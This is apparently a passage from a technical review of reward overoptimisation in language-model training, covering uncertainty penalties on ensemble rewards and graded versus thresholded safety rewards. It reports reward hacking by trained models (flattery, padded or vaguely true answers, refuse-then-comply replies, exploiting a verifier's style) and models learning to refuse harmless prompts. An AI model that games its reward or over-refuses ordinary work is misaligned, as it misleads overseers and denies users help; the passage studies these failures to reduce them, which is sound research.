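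Counting evidence twice can make a system too strict instead. Suppose 1% of messages are harmful, and a guard flags 80% of harmful messages and 4% of harmless ones. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by 20, which raises the probability to 17%. If a second guard is equally good and its errors are independent, two flags raise the probability to 80%, and the service should block the message. But if the second guard always agrees with the first, its flag adds no information, so the probability is still 17% and the service should review the message.

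An engineer can avoid these errors by recording which corrections each component has made and applying each correction only once, preferably where the system chooses an action. Multiplying steering strength by a shrinkage factor, a detection probability and a support gate, as suggested earlier, is sound only if the detection probability has not already been lowered for poor support.

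## Penalising uncertain rewards in training

Training a language model on a reward model's scores pushes the language model towards any response that the reward model overrates. Developers can reduce this effect by lowering uncertain rewards, which researchers call pessimism, or by limiting how much uncertain rewards change the language model.

### Why training finds the errors

Suppose 100 responses to a prompt are equally good, and the reward model's errors in scoring them are random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will, on average, be about 2.5 points too high. With 1,000 responses, the excess rises to 3.2. Although the scores are right on average across all the responses, they are too high on average for the response chosen by its score. If the responses also differ in true quality, with a standard deviation of 1, error accounts for about half of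 the top response's apparent lead over the average.

Selection also favours responses with the most uncertain scores. Suppose the 100 responses are equally good again, but the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for 90 of them and 2 for the other ten. On average, the highest score will be about 1.2 points too high among the 90 and about 3.1 points too high among the ten, so the selected response will usually be one of the ten.

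*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this problem in best-of-N sampling, where a system generates N responses and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The reward model may be accurate on typical responses, but the selected response becomes less typical as N grows. Training can move much further from typical responses, because it shifts the model towards high scores thousands of times and each shift changes the responses that the model generates next.

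In reward overoptimisation, the reward model's scores keep rising while the true quality of the responses levels off and then falls. Researchers usually detect this with a "gold" reward model, a stronger model that stands in for human judges and is not used in training. Hahami and colleagues credit Gao, Schulman and Hilton with establishing the pattern in 2023, and list flattery and needlessly long answers among its symptoms.

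### The KL penalty

Developers usually limit overoptimisation by charging the model for moving away from where it started. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ E_{x \sim D}\Big[E_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the collection $D$, $y$ is a response, and $E$ means an average. The model in training is $\pi$, and $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that it answers $x$ with $y$. A frozen copy from before this stage of training is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reward model's score is $r(x,y)$, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

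$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)},$$

which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. The best possible model under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The exponential magnifies the reward model's errors. Overrating a response by 2 points multiplies its odds against an accurately scored one by $e^{2/\beta}$, which is 1.2 at $\beta = 10$, 7.4 at $\beta = 1$ and about 3,000 at $\beta = 0.25$. Underrating it by 2 points divides the odds by the same factor, but the two errors do not cancel, because at $\beta = 1$ the average of 7.4 and 1/7.4 is 3.8. For normally distributed errors with variance $\sigma^2$, the average factor is $e^{\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$. Training therefore tends to favour uncertain responses even when the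 reward model is right on average.

The KL penalty cannot correct this, because it depends only on how probable a response is under the model in training and the original model. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024), Zhai, Zhang and colleagues point out that the penalty for a bad response can even be negative, if the model in training gives it a lower probability than the original did. They add a second penalty for the reward model's uncertainty.

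### Three ways to measure the spread

*RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the most common way to measure this uncertainty. An engineer trains several reward models from different random seeds, sometimes on resampled data, and takes the variance of their scores. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs. To save computation, the models shared one network except for the final layer. They scored responses on a scale of 1 to 20, and the median variance for preferred responses ranged from 3.8 to 5.1 across four test sets, which is a standard deviation of about 2.

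Much of this disagreement was harmless, because one reward model can score every response higher than another does and still rank them the same way. The variance of the score difference between the preferred and rejected responses averaged 2.37 for chat and 0.09 for reasoning questions. An engineer should therefore subtract each model's average score for a prompt before measuring how much the models' scores differ.

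A Bayesian last layer needs only one network. A reward model ends by multiplying a list of numbers $e$, which represents the prompt and response, by a list of weights $w$. The engineer keeps the rest of the network fixed and calculates a normal distribution over $w$ instead of a single best value. If that distribution has mean $\bar w$ and covariance $V$, the score has mean $\bar w \cdot e$ and variance $e^\top V e$. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use a closely related measure,

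$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \epsilon I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top,$$

where the sum covers the responses in the preference data, $I$ is the identity matrix, $\epsilon$ is a small constant and $b$ sets the scale. If 10,000 training responses of length 1 lie along one direction and 100 lie along another at right angles, a new response along the sparser direction is about ten times as uncertain. $U$ is thus a measure of data support, since it depends on which responses the data contain and not directly on which ones people preferred. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, $U$ rose as the model's scores separated from the gold scores. An ensemble of three smaller models tracked the gap less well, especially for summaries.

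A reward model can also output a distribution directly. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, train one that returns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response. The probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is then

$$E\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}\right], \qquad z \sim N(\mu_1 - \mu_2,\ \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2).$$

Fitting reward distributions to ordinary preference data narrows them when the preferred response already has the higher mean reward and widens them when the rejected response does.

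Sun and colleagues measure uncertainty by the average overlap between a response's distribution and those of other recent responses, not by $\sigma$ itself. Two normal curves with standard deviation 1 have an overlap of 1 if their means coincide, 0.61 if the means are 2 apart and 0.14 if they are 4 apart. A response with an unusually high mean therefore overlaps little with the others and gets a small penalty, even though overoptimisation produces exactly this kind of response.

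The three methods measure different kinds of uncertainty. Disagreement in an ensemble mostly reflects randomness in how the models were fitted, while a Bayesian last layer reflects how well the training data cover an input. A distribution fitted to preferences also reflects disagreement among the people who labelled the data. When Sun and colleagues reversed some of the labels, uncertainty peaked when about half were reversed. Penalising this kind of uncertainty may teach a model to avoid contested answers, even where the reward model correctly predicts the average opinion. Hahami and colleagues add that any variance is useful only if it tracks real errors, and suggest that labels retain how confident the annotators were.

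### Deriving a pessimistic reward

Let $p$ be the distribution of possible rewards for one response. With an ensemble of $K$ models, each model's score has probability $1/K$. Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who replaces $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$ but pays $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)$ for the change. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

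$$\tilde r = \min_Q\big\{E_Q[r] + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

To solve this, let $C = E_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and define a distribution that shifts weight towards low rewards, $Q^* = p\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$. Taking logarithms gives $\log p = \log Q^* + r/\beta + \log C$. Substituting this into the KL term gives

$$E_Q[r] + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p) = \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta \log C.$$

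A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the adversary's best choice is $Q^*$, and

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

This formula contains the three rules that Coste and colleagues introduced for ensembles in 2023: use the mean score, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Expanding it in powers of $1/\beta$ gives

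$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \dots,$$

where $\kappa_3$ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. As $\beta$ becomes very large, every term after $\mu$ vanishes and the rule becomes the mean. If the rewards are normally distributed, the series stops after two terms, which gives the mean minus the variance times $1/(2\beta)$.

For very small $\beta$, let $r_{\min}$ be the lowest score in the ensemble and factor it out:

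$$\tilde r = r_{\min} - \beta\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_i e^{-(r_i - r_{\min})/\beta}\Big).$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, only the models that gave the lowest score still contribute to the sum. The logarithm approaches a constant, so its product with $\beta$ goes to zero, and the rule reduces to taking the minimum score.

The adversary's $\beta$ can differ from the one in the KL penalty, but Hahami and colleagues use the same value for both to avoid tuning a second setting. There is also a direct argument for using the same value when training uses one unbiased score with normal errors. These errors inflate a response's weight by an average factor of $e^{\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$, and lowering the score by $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ cancels that factor exactly.

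### Ten reward models and one suspect response

In the earlier example of ten reward models, suppose the eight that approved of the suspect response gave it 2 points and the other two gave it −3. The mean is 1 and the sample variance is 40/9, or about 4.4. The pessimistic reward then depends heavily on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Exact pessimistic reward | Mean minus $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ |
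|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 97% | −1.42 | −1.22 |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | −2.60 | −7.89 |

At $\beta = 1$, for example, the average of $e^{-r}$ is $0.8e^{-2} + 0.2e^{3} = 4.13$, and minus its logarithm is −1.42. If all ten models gave a plainer response 0 points, training on the mean would favour the suspect response, but the exact pessimistic reward would favour it only if $\beta$ were above about 2.6.

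The normal approximation works well at $\beta = 10$ but fails at $\beta = 0.25$, where it gives a reward far below −3, the lowest of the ten scores. No reweighting of those scores could justify a reward below −3. The approximation goes lower because a normal curve has a tail below −3, and a small $\beta$ gives that tail more weight. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, since a few scores give poor estimates of anything beyond the variance. An engineer who uses it with a small $\beta$ could at least stop the reward from falling below the ensemble's minimum.

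### Why the Bayesian version raises uncertain rewards

Hahami and colleagues also derive a reward from Bayes' rule, and it moves in the opposite direction. They suppose that a response with reward $r$ is "optimal" with probability $e^{r/\beta}$, after shifting the scale so that the highest possible reward is zero. If the reward is uncertain, that probability becomes the average $E_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the starting probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The result has the same form as the solution to the KL objective, with an effective reward of

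$$\beta\log E_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

This is never below the mean, and for normal rewards it equals $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. The exponential makes a high possible reward add more than a low one takes away. For the suspect response at $\beta = 1$, the eight high scores contribute 5.91 to the average and the two low ones contribute 0.01, so the effective reward is 1.78 and would still be 1.78 if the two low scores were −100.

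The optimism comes from the assumed exponential, not from Bayes' rule. A developer maximising expected reward minus the KL penalty would use the mean. Optimism can help in choosing which responses to show human raters, because their answers reduce the uncertainty. But when training uses the score directly, nobody checks the response first, and optimism makes overoptimisation worse.

### Experiments with penalties

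According to Hahami and colleagues, Coste and colleagues found that the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions in work from 2023 and 2024. But taking the minimum sometimes did worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

Zhai and colleagues trained an ensemble of five reward models that shared one network and differed only in small add-on matrices. At first the models were too alike for their disagreement to be informative. Adding a term to the training loss that rewards differences between the matrices largely fixed this problem. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Training on the ensemble's mean reward still led to overoptimisation, but penalising the standard deviation removed it across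 four random seeds. With the penalty, the summaries scored lower on the ensemble but higher on the gold model.

Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model with several kinds of reward, including ensembles of five. A language model judged its answers against those of GPT-4o.

| Reward used in training | Best win rate | Training step at the best win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
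| Ensemble mean | 47.0% | 896 |
| Ensemble minimum | 50.3% | 896 |
| Ensemble mean minus variance | 47.8% | 896 |
| Distribution with overlap penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

The ensembles delayed the decline by about 250 steps but barely changed the best result. The overlap penalty delayed the decline longer and improved the best result more. Some of its advantage may come from tuning, since Sun and colleagues compared several strengths for their own penalty but took the ensemble's from earlier work. They also found that the model trained with a single reward model had started to refuse harmless questions, while the one trained with the overlap penalty answered them.

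### Dividing by the variance

Banerjee and colleagues divide by the variance instead of subtracting it. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan's *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) presents the same line of work, with some of the same text and figures. If $R$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma^2$ its variance, the training signal is

$$S = \frac{R - c}{\sigma^2},$$

where $c$ is the average score for the prompt, weighted so that more certain scores count more. Suppose three responses score 4, 2 and 1, with variances of 8, 0.5 and 0.5. Then $c$ is 1.58, and the signals are 0.30, 0.85 and −1.15. Training pushes hardest towards the response that scored 2, because the 4 is too uncertain to count for much.

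Subtracting a large penalty can push an uncertain response well below its starting probability, while dividing keeps it close to that probability, much as the support gate leaves unfamiliar inputs almost unsteered. Subtracting $c$ must come first, because dividing a negative score by a large variance would make an uncertain bad response look better. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also shrinks uncertain scores with a reciprocal, combining a model's uncertainty with disagreement among three simulated annotators.

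Banerjee and colleagues define risk as the chance that training leaves the model no better than it started. If the reward errors are normally distributed, this chance depends on a signal-to-noise ratio, and they prove that weighting changes by the inverse of the error covariance maximises that ratio. Dividing by the variance is the special case in which errors on different responses are independent. The proof covers only changes small enough to keep every response's probability above zero.

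The simplest simulation has three possible responses, and the worst of them has the noisiest score. Training that ignored the variances of the scores had a 39% chance of ending worse than it started, compared with 0.15% for training that used them. The 0.15% cannot be a simple count, because the simulation drew only 1,000 sets of scores and 0.15% of 1,000 is 1.5. The example is also unusually favourable to using the variances. In simulations with 50 to 1,000 responses, where the largest variance could be 50 times the smallest, using them reduced the risk from 16–19% to 5–7%. When every response has the same variance, the method has no advantage.

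The 2025 paper tested this on seven pairings of a language model with a source of rewards. For each pairing, it trained 80 models with the penalty and 80 without. With GPT-2 and an ensemble, the penalty cut the share of models that ended no better than they started from 29% to 5%. In the other six pairings, the share fell from 18–48% to 6–41%. The average reward did not improve significantly in any of them, so the benefit was more consistent results. These six pairings also used artificial noise. A language model gave a range of scores for each response, training used a random number from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. The six tests therefore don't show what happens when the whole range is wrong.

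The current version of the 2024 paper has a more demanding test with a separate gold reward model. It compares the risk at several KL distances from the starting model:

| Training signal | Pythia-1.4B, risk at distance 0.5 → 8 | Qwen2.5-7B, risk at distance 0.5 → 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 15.5% → 37.8% | 27.7% → 64.3% |
| Score minus 0.1 × variance | 15.7% → 37.2% | 26.7% → 62.3% |
| Variance-weighted score | 14.8% → 24.7% | 7.0% → 4.7% |

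Variance weighting clearly did best, and its advantage grew at larger distances, where overoptimisation is worst. The subtraction rule barely differed from ordinary training, but this was not a fair test of the rule as developers usually use it. Coste and colleagues subtract the variance from the ensemble's mean score, and taking the mean removes some of the noise, whereas every method here started from a single ensemble member's score.

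There are other reasons for caution. The reward models picked the response people preferred only 58.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so there was an unusual amount of noise to remove. The paper also gives the number of Qwen results per distance as 20 in one place and 60 to 69 in another. The proof does not explain the success either, because real responses have such tiny probabilities that no usable amount of training meets the proof's condition. Models with 7 billion parameters are also small by current standards. The 2024 tests by Zhai and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues used models of the same size, so none of this work shows how well uncertainty penalties work in the largest models.

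### Errors that all the reward models share

As with resampled steering vectors, agreement between reward models does not rule out an error they all share. If all ten overrate long answers by the same amount, training will produce long answers. Errors that are only partly shared also make the penalty too small. If each model's error has a variance of 4, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.75, the expected variance between the models' scores is only 1, however many models there are, so a penalty based on it is a quarter of the right size.

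*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a matching result for averaging. With $n$ unbiased reward models, the true reward after training approaches the best achievable value, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the models share a bias, training approaches whatever scores best on the biased average. Shared bias is the most serious objection to ensembles, because developers usually build them from one base model and one set of preferences. For example, the ten models of Banerjee and colleagues differed only in their final layer.

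Reward models should make less similar errors if they are trained on different data, or if their pretraining uses different seeds, as Eisenstein and colleagues proposed. Developers also need to compare the models' scores with fresh human judgements, particularly on responses from late in training.

### How many reward models are enough?

The variance is hard to estimate from a few models. With $K$ normally distributed scores, the estimate's typical relative error is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, which is 71% for five models, 47% for ten and 32% for twenty. With five models, a penalty that should be 2 points could easily be calculated as 0.6 or 3.4. Training will also favour responses whose variance the ensemble underestimates, just as it favours those whose reward the ensemble overestimates.

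An ensemble can easily miss a problem that few reward models would flag. If one in five reward models would flag a response, an ensemble of five has a 33% chance of containing none that do. All five scores may then agree, in which case the response is not penalised.

A rough estimate of the variances can be better than none. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' simulations, the risk was 3.4% when training ignored the variances and 0.8% when it used their exact values. Estimating the variances from ten models gave a risk of 1.3%, and estimating them from five gave 2.3%. With only three models the risk was 5.2%, which was worse than ignoring the variances.

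The method also worked with five reward models in Qwen2.5-7B, where the risk was 14% to 22%, compared with 48% to 74% for ordinary training. Ordinary training does not use the variance, yet it was riskier here than with twenty reward models, so the ensembles must have differed in some way other than size. This makes the comparison between sizes less clean than the one in the simulation.

### When pessimism blocks real improvement

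An uncertainty penalty lowers the score of an unfamiliar response whether the response exploits the reward model or is better than anything in the preference data. Suppose a new kind of answer is worth 3 points, the reward model scores it correctly, and the variance is 4. At $\beta = 0.5$ the normal formula subtracts 4 points, which leaves the answer at −1, below a familiar one worth 0. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may be too conservative for good answers that differ slightly from the training data. When Sun and colleagues made their penalty five times as strong as the best setting, the model failed to learn a stable way of answering.

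Zhang and colleagues argue that penalising each response separately is too pessimistic, because it assumes that the reward model is wrong in the worst possible way about every response at once. A single set of final-layer weights usually cannot be the worst for every response. Suppose $M$ is the identity matrix, $b$ is 1, and the model gives two responses, represented by $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, equally often. Each response loses 1.41 points if they are penalised separately. But the worst weights for each response are different, and the worst single set lowers their average reward by only 1 point. Zhang and colleagues therefore train against the worst single set of weights. They also measure rewards relative to reference answers of reasonable quality, so that the penalty applies only to differences between the model's answers and the reference answers.

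Human judges and GPT-4 compared the resulting models. For summaries, the new method beat ordinary training 75% to 18%, with the rest tied. Much of that lead came from the reference answers, so a comparison with ordinary training that also used them better measures what pessimism contributed. In that comparison, the new method won 55% to 39% on summaries and 35.5% to 25% on conversations.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that keeping a model closer to its starting point while it learns from a fixed set of preferences can increase reward hacking when it later trains on its own responses. This finding is about limiting how much the model changes, not about penalising uncertain rewards, but it undermines the assumption that more conservative training is always safer.

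Collecting better information avoids part of the trade-off. Hahami and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2026), who send cases to a stronger language model when the reward model is uncertain. If the stronger model is reliable, a good but unfamiliar answer can earn its full reward.

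## Graded and hard interventions compared

Most comparisons between graded and hard interventions change several things at once, which makes it difficult to tell how much the grading contributed. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating its effect. They trained language models to be safer using one safety judge and two forms of reward. One reward was the judge's probability, and the other was that probability thresholded at 0.5.

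### One judge, two rewards

The judge, Jev, is a commercial model from TypeSafe. It answers a fixed question about a response, such as whether the response helps cause harm, and returns only the probability that the answer is yes. If $p$ is the probability of harm, the graded reward for a response to a harmful prompt is $1-p$. The hard reward is 1 if $p$ is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. On harmless prompts, both versions use the same graded reward for not refusing.

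Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). At each step, the model generated eight responses to each of 32 prompts, and training raised the probability of responses that scored above their group's average reward. They ran each condition with two random seeds, but tested the hard reward only on Llama. Eleven runs used the graded reward, some with an extra reward for helpfulness or different training settings.

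The main question was what happened to harmful responses that Jev passed with at least 93% confidence. Jev cannot identify its own misses, so a separate guard, Qwen3Guard, decided which responses were harmful. Lee and colleagues then calculated two figures. The share is the number of confident misses divided by the number of harmful responses. The amount is the same number divided by all responses to harmful prompts. The table compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299 in the four main Llama runs:

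| Reward and run | Harmful responses | Share confidently passed | Amount confidently passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded, first seed | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Graded, second seed | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Hard, first seed | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Hard, second seed | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

With the graded reward, the amount fell in all 11 runs, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. The share rose in nine of the 11, because training removed harm faster when Jev detected it than when Jev missed it. With the hard reward, the amount rose in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points, and both increases were statistically significant. When measured with a second guard, gpt-oss-120b, the amount also rose in both hard runs and fell in ten of the 11 graded ones.

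An ordinary safety benchmark would not have revealed the problem, because both rewards made the model look safer. On HarmBench's harmful prompts, the original Llama gave harmful answers 28.7% of the time. In two runs each, the hard reward cut this to 16.3% and 16.7%, and the graded reward to 4.0% and 15.3%.

### Why cutting the score may hurt training

GRPO turns each reward $r_i$ into a push of size

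$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}.$$

If all eight rewards for a prompt are equal, the model learns nothing from that prompt. On Llama, this happened in 92% of the harmful-prompt groups under the hard reward and in 70% to 75% under the graded one. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in training for mathematics, when a checker marks every attempt at a hard problem as wrong.

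An example suggests why this matters for confident misses. Suppose seven of the eight responses are refusals with $p = 0.001$, and the eighth is a harmful answer that Jev scores at only 0.05. Under the hard reward all eight get 1, so training does not discourage the harmful answer. Under the graded reward the refusals get 0.999 and the harmful answer gets 0.95. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies this small difference, giving the harmful answer a normalized reward of −2.65, the same as if Jev had scored it at 1. Training can therefore discourage a harmful answer that Jev passes, as long as Jev scores it slightly higher for harm than the other responses. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

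The same division can magnify noise. If eight harmless answers have scores between 0.001 and 0.002, the meaningless differences between those scores produce updates as large as those from a group that contains harmful answers.

Lee and colleagues also report that groups with a learning signal had a reward standard deviation of about 0.41 under the hard reward and 0.06 under the graded one, and they describe the hard reward's signal as oversized. This part of the explanation is weak because their training divided by the standard deviation, so a wider spread should not by itself have made the updates larger.

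Two other conditions suggest that missing signal is not the whole explanation either. In the first, a second model, gpt-4o-mini, gave yes/no verdicts on the cases where Jev was uncertain. On Llama, 74% to 77% of groups then had no signal, about the same as under the graded reward, but confidently passed harm rose. In the second, gpt-4o-mini gave yes/no verdicts on every response to a harmful prompt. On Qwen, 85% to 86% of groups then had no signal, but confidently passed harm fell slightly. None of these changes was significant, so they neither refute the explanation nor prove it.

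### Harm that confidence did not reveal

Before training, Lee and colleagues tested Jev on 1,609 responses that people had labelled. Its expected calibration error was only 0.014, but it confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses (11.2%). It made no confident false alarms. The low calibration error is unsurprising given Biswas's earlier argument, because 30 misses among 1,609 responses can add at most 0.019 to the error.

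Other guards would have caught only about half of Jev's 30 confident misses. When each guard could send the same proportion of cases to a second judge, Llama-Guard-3 confidently missed 15 of the 30 and WildGuard missed 16. Each would have missed three or four if its errors were independent of Jev's. Raising Jev's confidence threshold to 0.99 reduced its confident misses to 1.9% of harmful responses, but 63% of all responses then needed a second judge.

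Stronger judges did little better on responses from training. Two people labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two graded runs. Ten of the responses that Jev had confidently passed were harmful according to the final labels. The second judge in the experiments, gpt-4o-mini, caught none of the ten. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the rest.

Similar evidence comes from outside safety. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared Jev with three language models on tasks such as grading essays and rating dialogue. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to one of these models improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with ideal thresholds.

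Grading an intervention does not solve the problem of harmful inputs that get low scores. If a harmful input scores 0.03, a hard gate does nothing, and a steering tool that scales with the score applies only 3% of its full strength. In training, the graded reward may help only because GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt, a comparison that a deployed tool usually lacks.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

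Lee and colleagues ran the hard reward only twice, both times on the same model with 8 billion parameters. They also tested only the two extremes, so a reward with three or five levels might have worked as well as the full probability.

The human audit is small, and its labels are unreliable. Cohen's kappa between the two annotators was 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. None of the ten confident misses was labeled harmful by both annotators. Some of the apparent blind spot may therefore consist of answers on which reasonable people disagree, and the judge was not clearly wrong to pass those.

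A more serious problem is that Qwen3Guard overstated the harm. Of the 18 audited responses that it classified as unsafe and Jev confidently passed, only two were harmful according to the final human labels. If that proportion also applied to the hard runs, the true increase would be about 0.2 percentage points instead of 1.5 to 1.7, but this is unknown because the audit covered only graded runs. The increase was also concentrated in medical and mental-health prompts, where it was 5.2 and 6.7 points. That result rests on fewer than 60 of these prompts from early in each run, and gpt-oss-120b's labels showed no significant change on them.

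A graded reward is not always safe. When Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard and kept the reward graded, the rate of confidently passed harm, as measured with gpt-oss-120b, rose significantly in one seed, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses behind the rise began with a refusal and then gave the requested content. Measurements with Qwen3Guard showed no increase, so a developer who relied on that guard alone would have missed it.

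The study is still the best direct evidence on the question, because changing the form of the reward reversed the trend in both seeds and under both guards. It supports using Jev's probability instead of a cut-off version of it in this kind of training, but it is much weaker evidence about hard interventions in general.

### When a finer score gives a worse lesson

Another experiment had the opposite result. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained models to make fewer false claims. Their hard reward was 1 if a verifier found no contradiction between the whole answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. They compared it with a continuous reward based on the proportion of an answer's claims that the documents supported.

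In Qwen3-8B, the hard reward cut false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, and the continuous reward cut them to 40.6%. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality, fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with the continuous reward but only to 53.9 with the hard one. The model trained with the continuous reward had learned to make vague statements that were trivially true and to add correct but irrelevant facts.

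These rewards measured different things, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of grading. Two further tests come closer to doing so. When Chen and colleagues had the same verifier give a rating from 0 to 10, the model learned to exploit the verifier's preference for certain styles. But converting the continuous score to a yes/no reward at a threshold of 0.5 did not prevent the loss of quality either. Checking the whole answer for any contradiction seems to have mattered at least as much as using a yes/no reward.

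The two studies are compatible if what matters is whether small differences in score reflect real differences in the property. Jev's probabilities apparently still carried information about harm among responses on the same side of 0.5, whereas the 0-to-10 rating also reflected style. *What Broke & Why* (2026) similarly advises that a continuous reward is safer the closer the measured quantity is to the actual goal. A developer can test this by having people rank responses that all fall on one side of the threshold and checking whether the scores give the same order. If the orders differ, the finer score mostly gives the model something to exploit.

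A hard reward offers no protection against a faulty verifier. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a faulty verifier accepted 69.5% of answers before GRPO training and 99.4% after it, while the proportion of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. More than half of the accepted answers were already wrong before training, so the result shows how fast such a fault can spread more than how often it arises.

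### Side effects of partial interventions

Whether a partial intervention is better than a full one depends on how its costs grow with strength. Let $s$ be the strength, from 0 to 1. Suppose that an input needs the intervention with probability $p$, that leaving it out entirely costs $H$, and that applying it fully to an input that doesn't need it costs $D$. If both costs change in proportion to strength, the expected cost is

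$$pH(1-s) + (1-p)Ds.$$

This is linear in $s$, so its minimum is at $s = 0$ or $s = 1$. The best policy is therefore the same threshold that the expected-cost rule gives, and grading cannot improve on it.

Suppose instead that a small shortfall or a small unnecessary push does little damage, and that the damage grows with the square. The expected cost is then $pH(1-s)^2 + (1-p)Ds^2$, and the best strength is

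$$s = \frac{pH}{pH + (1-p)D}.$$

If a missing push and an unnecessary one are equally bad, $s = p$, which is the rule in dynamically scaled steering. With $H = D = 1$, the expected loss is $p(1-p)$, compared with the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$ for the best yes/no choice. Grading halves the expected loss at $p = 0.5$, from 0.5 to 0.25, but reduces it by only 1% at $p = 0.01$, from 0.01 to 0.0099. Grading therefore helps most in uncertain cases and hardly at all when the tool's estimate is close to 0 or 1. If a missing push is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary one, the best strength at $p = 0.1$ is 0.85, so scaling by the probability alone would be far too weak.

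Steering probably does disproportionately more harm as it gets stronger, because weak steering often leaves a model's fluency intact while strong steering ruins it. But some actions, such as an AI agent running a command that deletes a database, have no useful half-strength version.

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the form of the reward made little consistent difference to side effects. Llama refused harmless prompts that look harmful 25.6% and 15.7% of the time after graded training, and 9.0% and 24.0% after hard training. Both forms also made its answers worse. A language model preferred the graded models' answers to the original's only 22.7% and 34.1% of the time, and the hard models' answers 27.5% and 33.9%. Adding a reward for helpfulness to the graded version raised its preference rates to 59.4% and 53.2%, and HarmBench attack success fell to 1.7% and 3.3%. A developer worried about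 side effects would gain more from measuring and rewarding helpfulness directly than from changing the form of the safety reward.

### Predictability and ease of audit

Hard rules are easier to state and check. Anthropic says such rules make its Claude models' actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable". An auditor can count how many harmful messages a guard blocked, and methods such as Learn-then-Test can certify that count. If a tool steered at 37% of full strength, it is unclear whether that counts as acting, so the auditor needs a record of the strength and a separate judgement of the output.

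Updates are also easier to check when a tool uses only the verdict. When Jev's supplier released a new version, Lee and colleagues rescored all 4,324 test items for 14 US cents. The two versions gave the same verdict on 98.2% to 99.3% of items, depending on the dataset, and the old confidence threshold still met its accuracy target. The developer of a verdict-only tool needs to know little else about the scores. A graded tool could still behave differently if, for example, many scores had moved from 0.6 to 0.9, so its developer would have to compare the whole range of scores.

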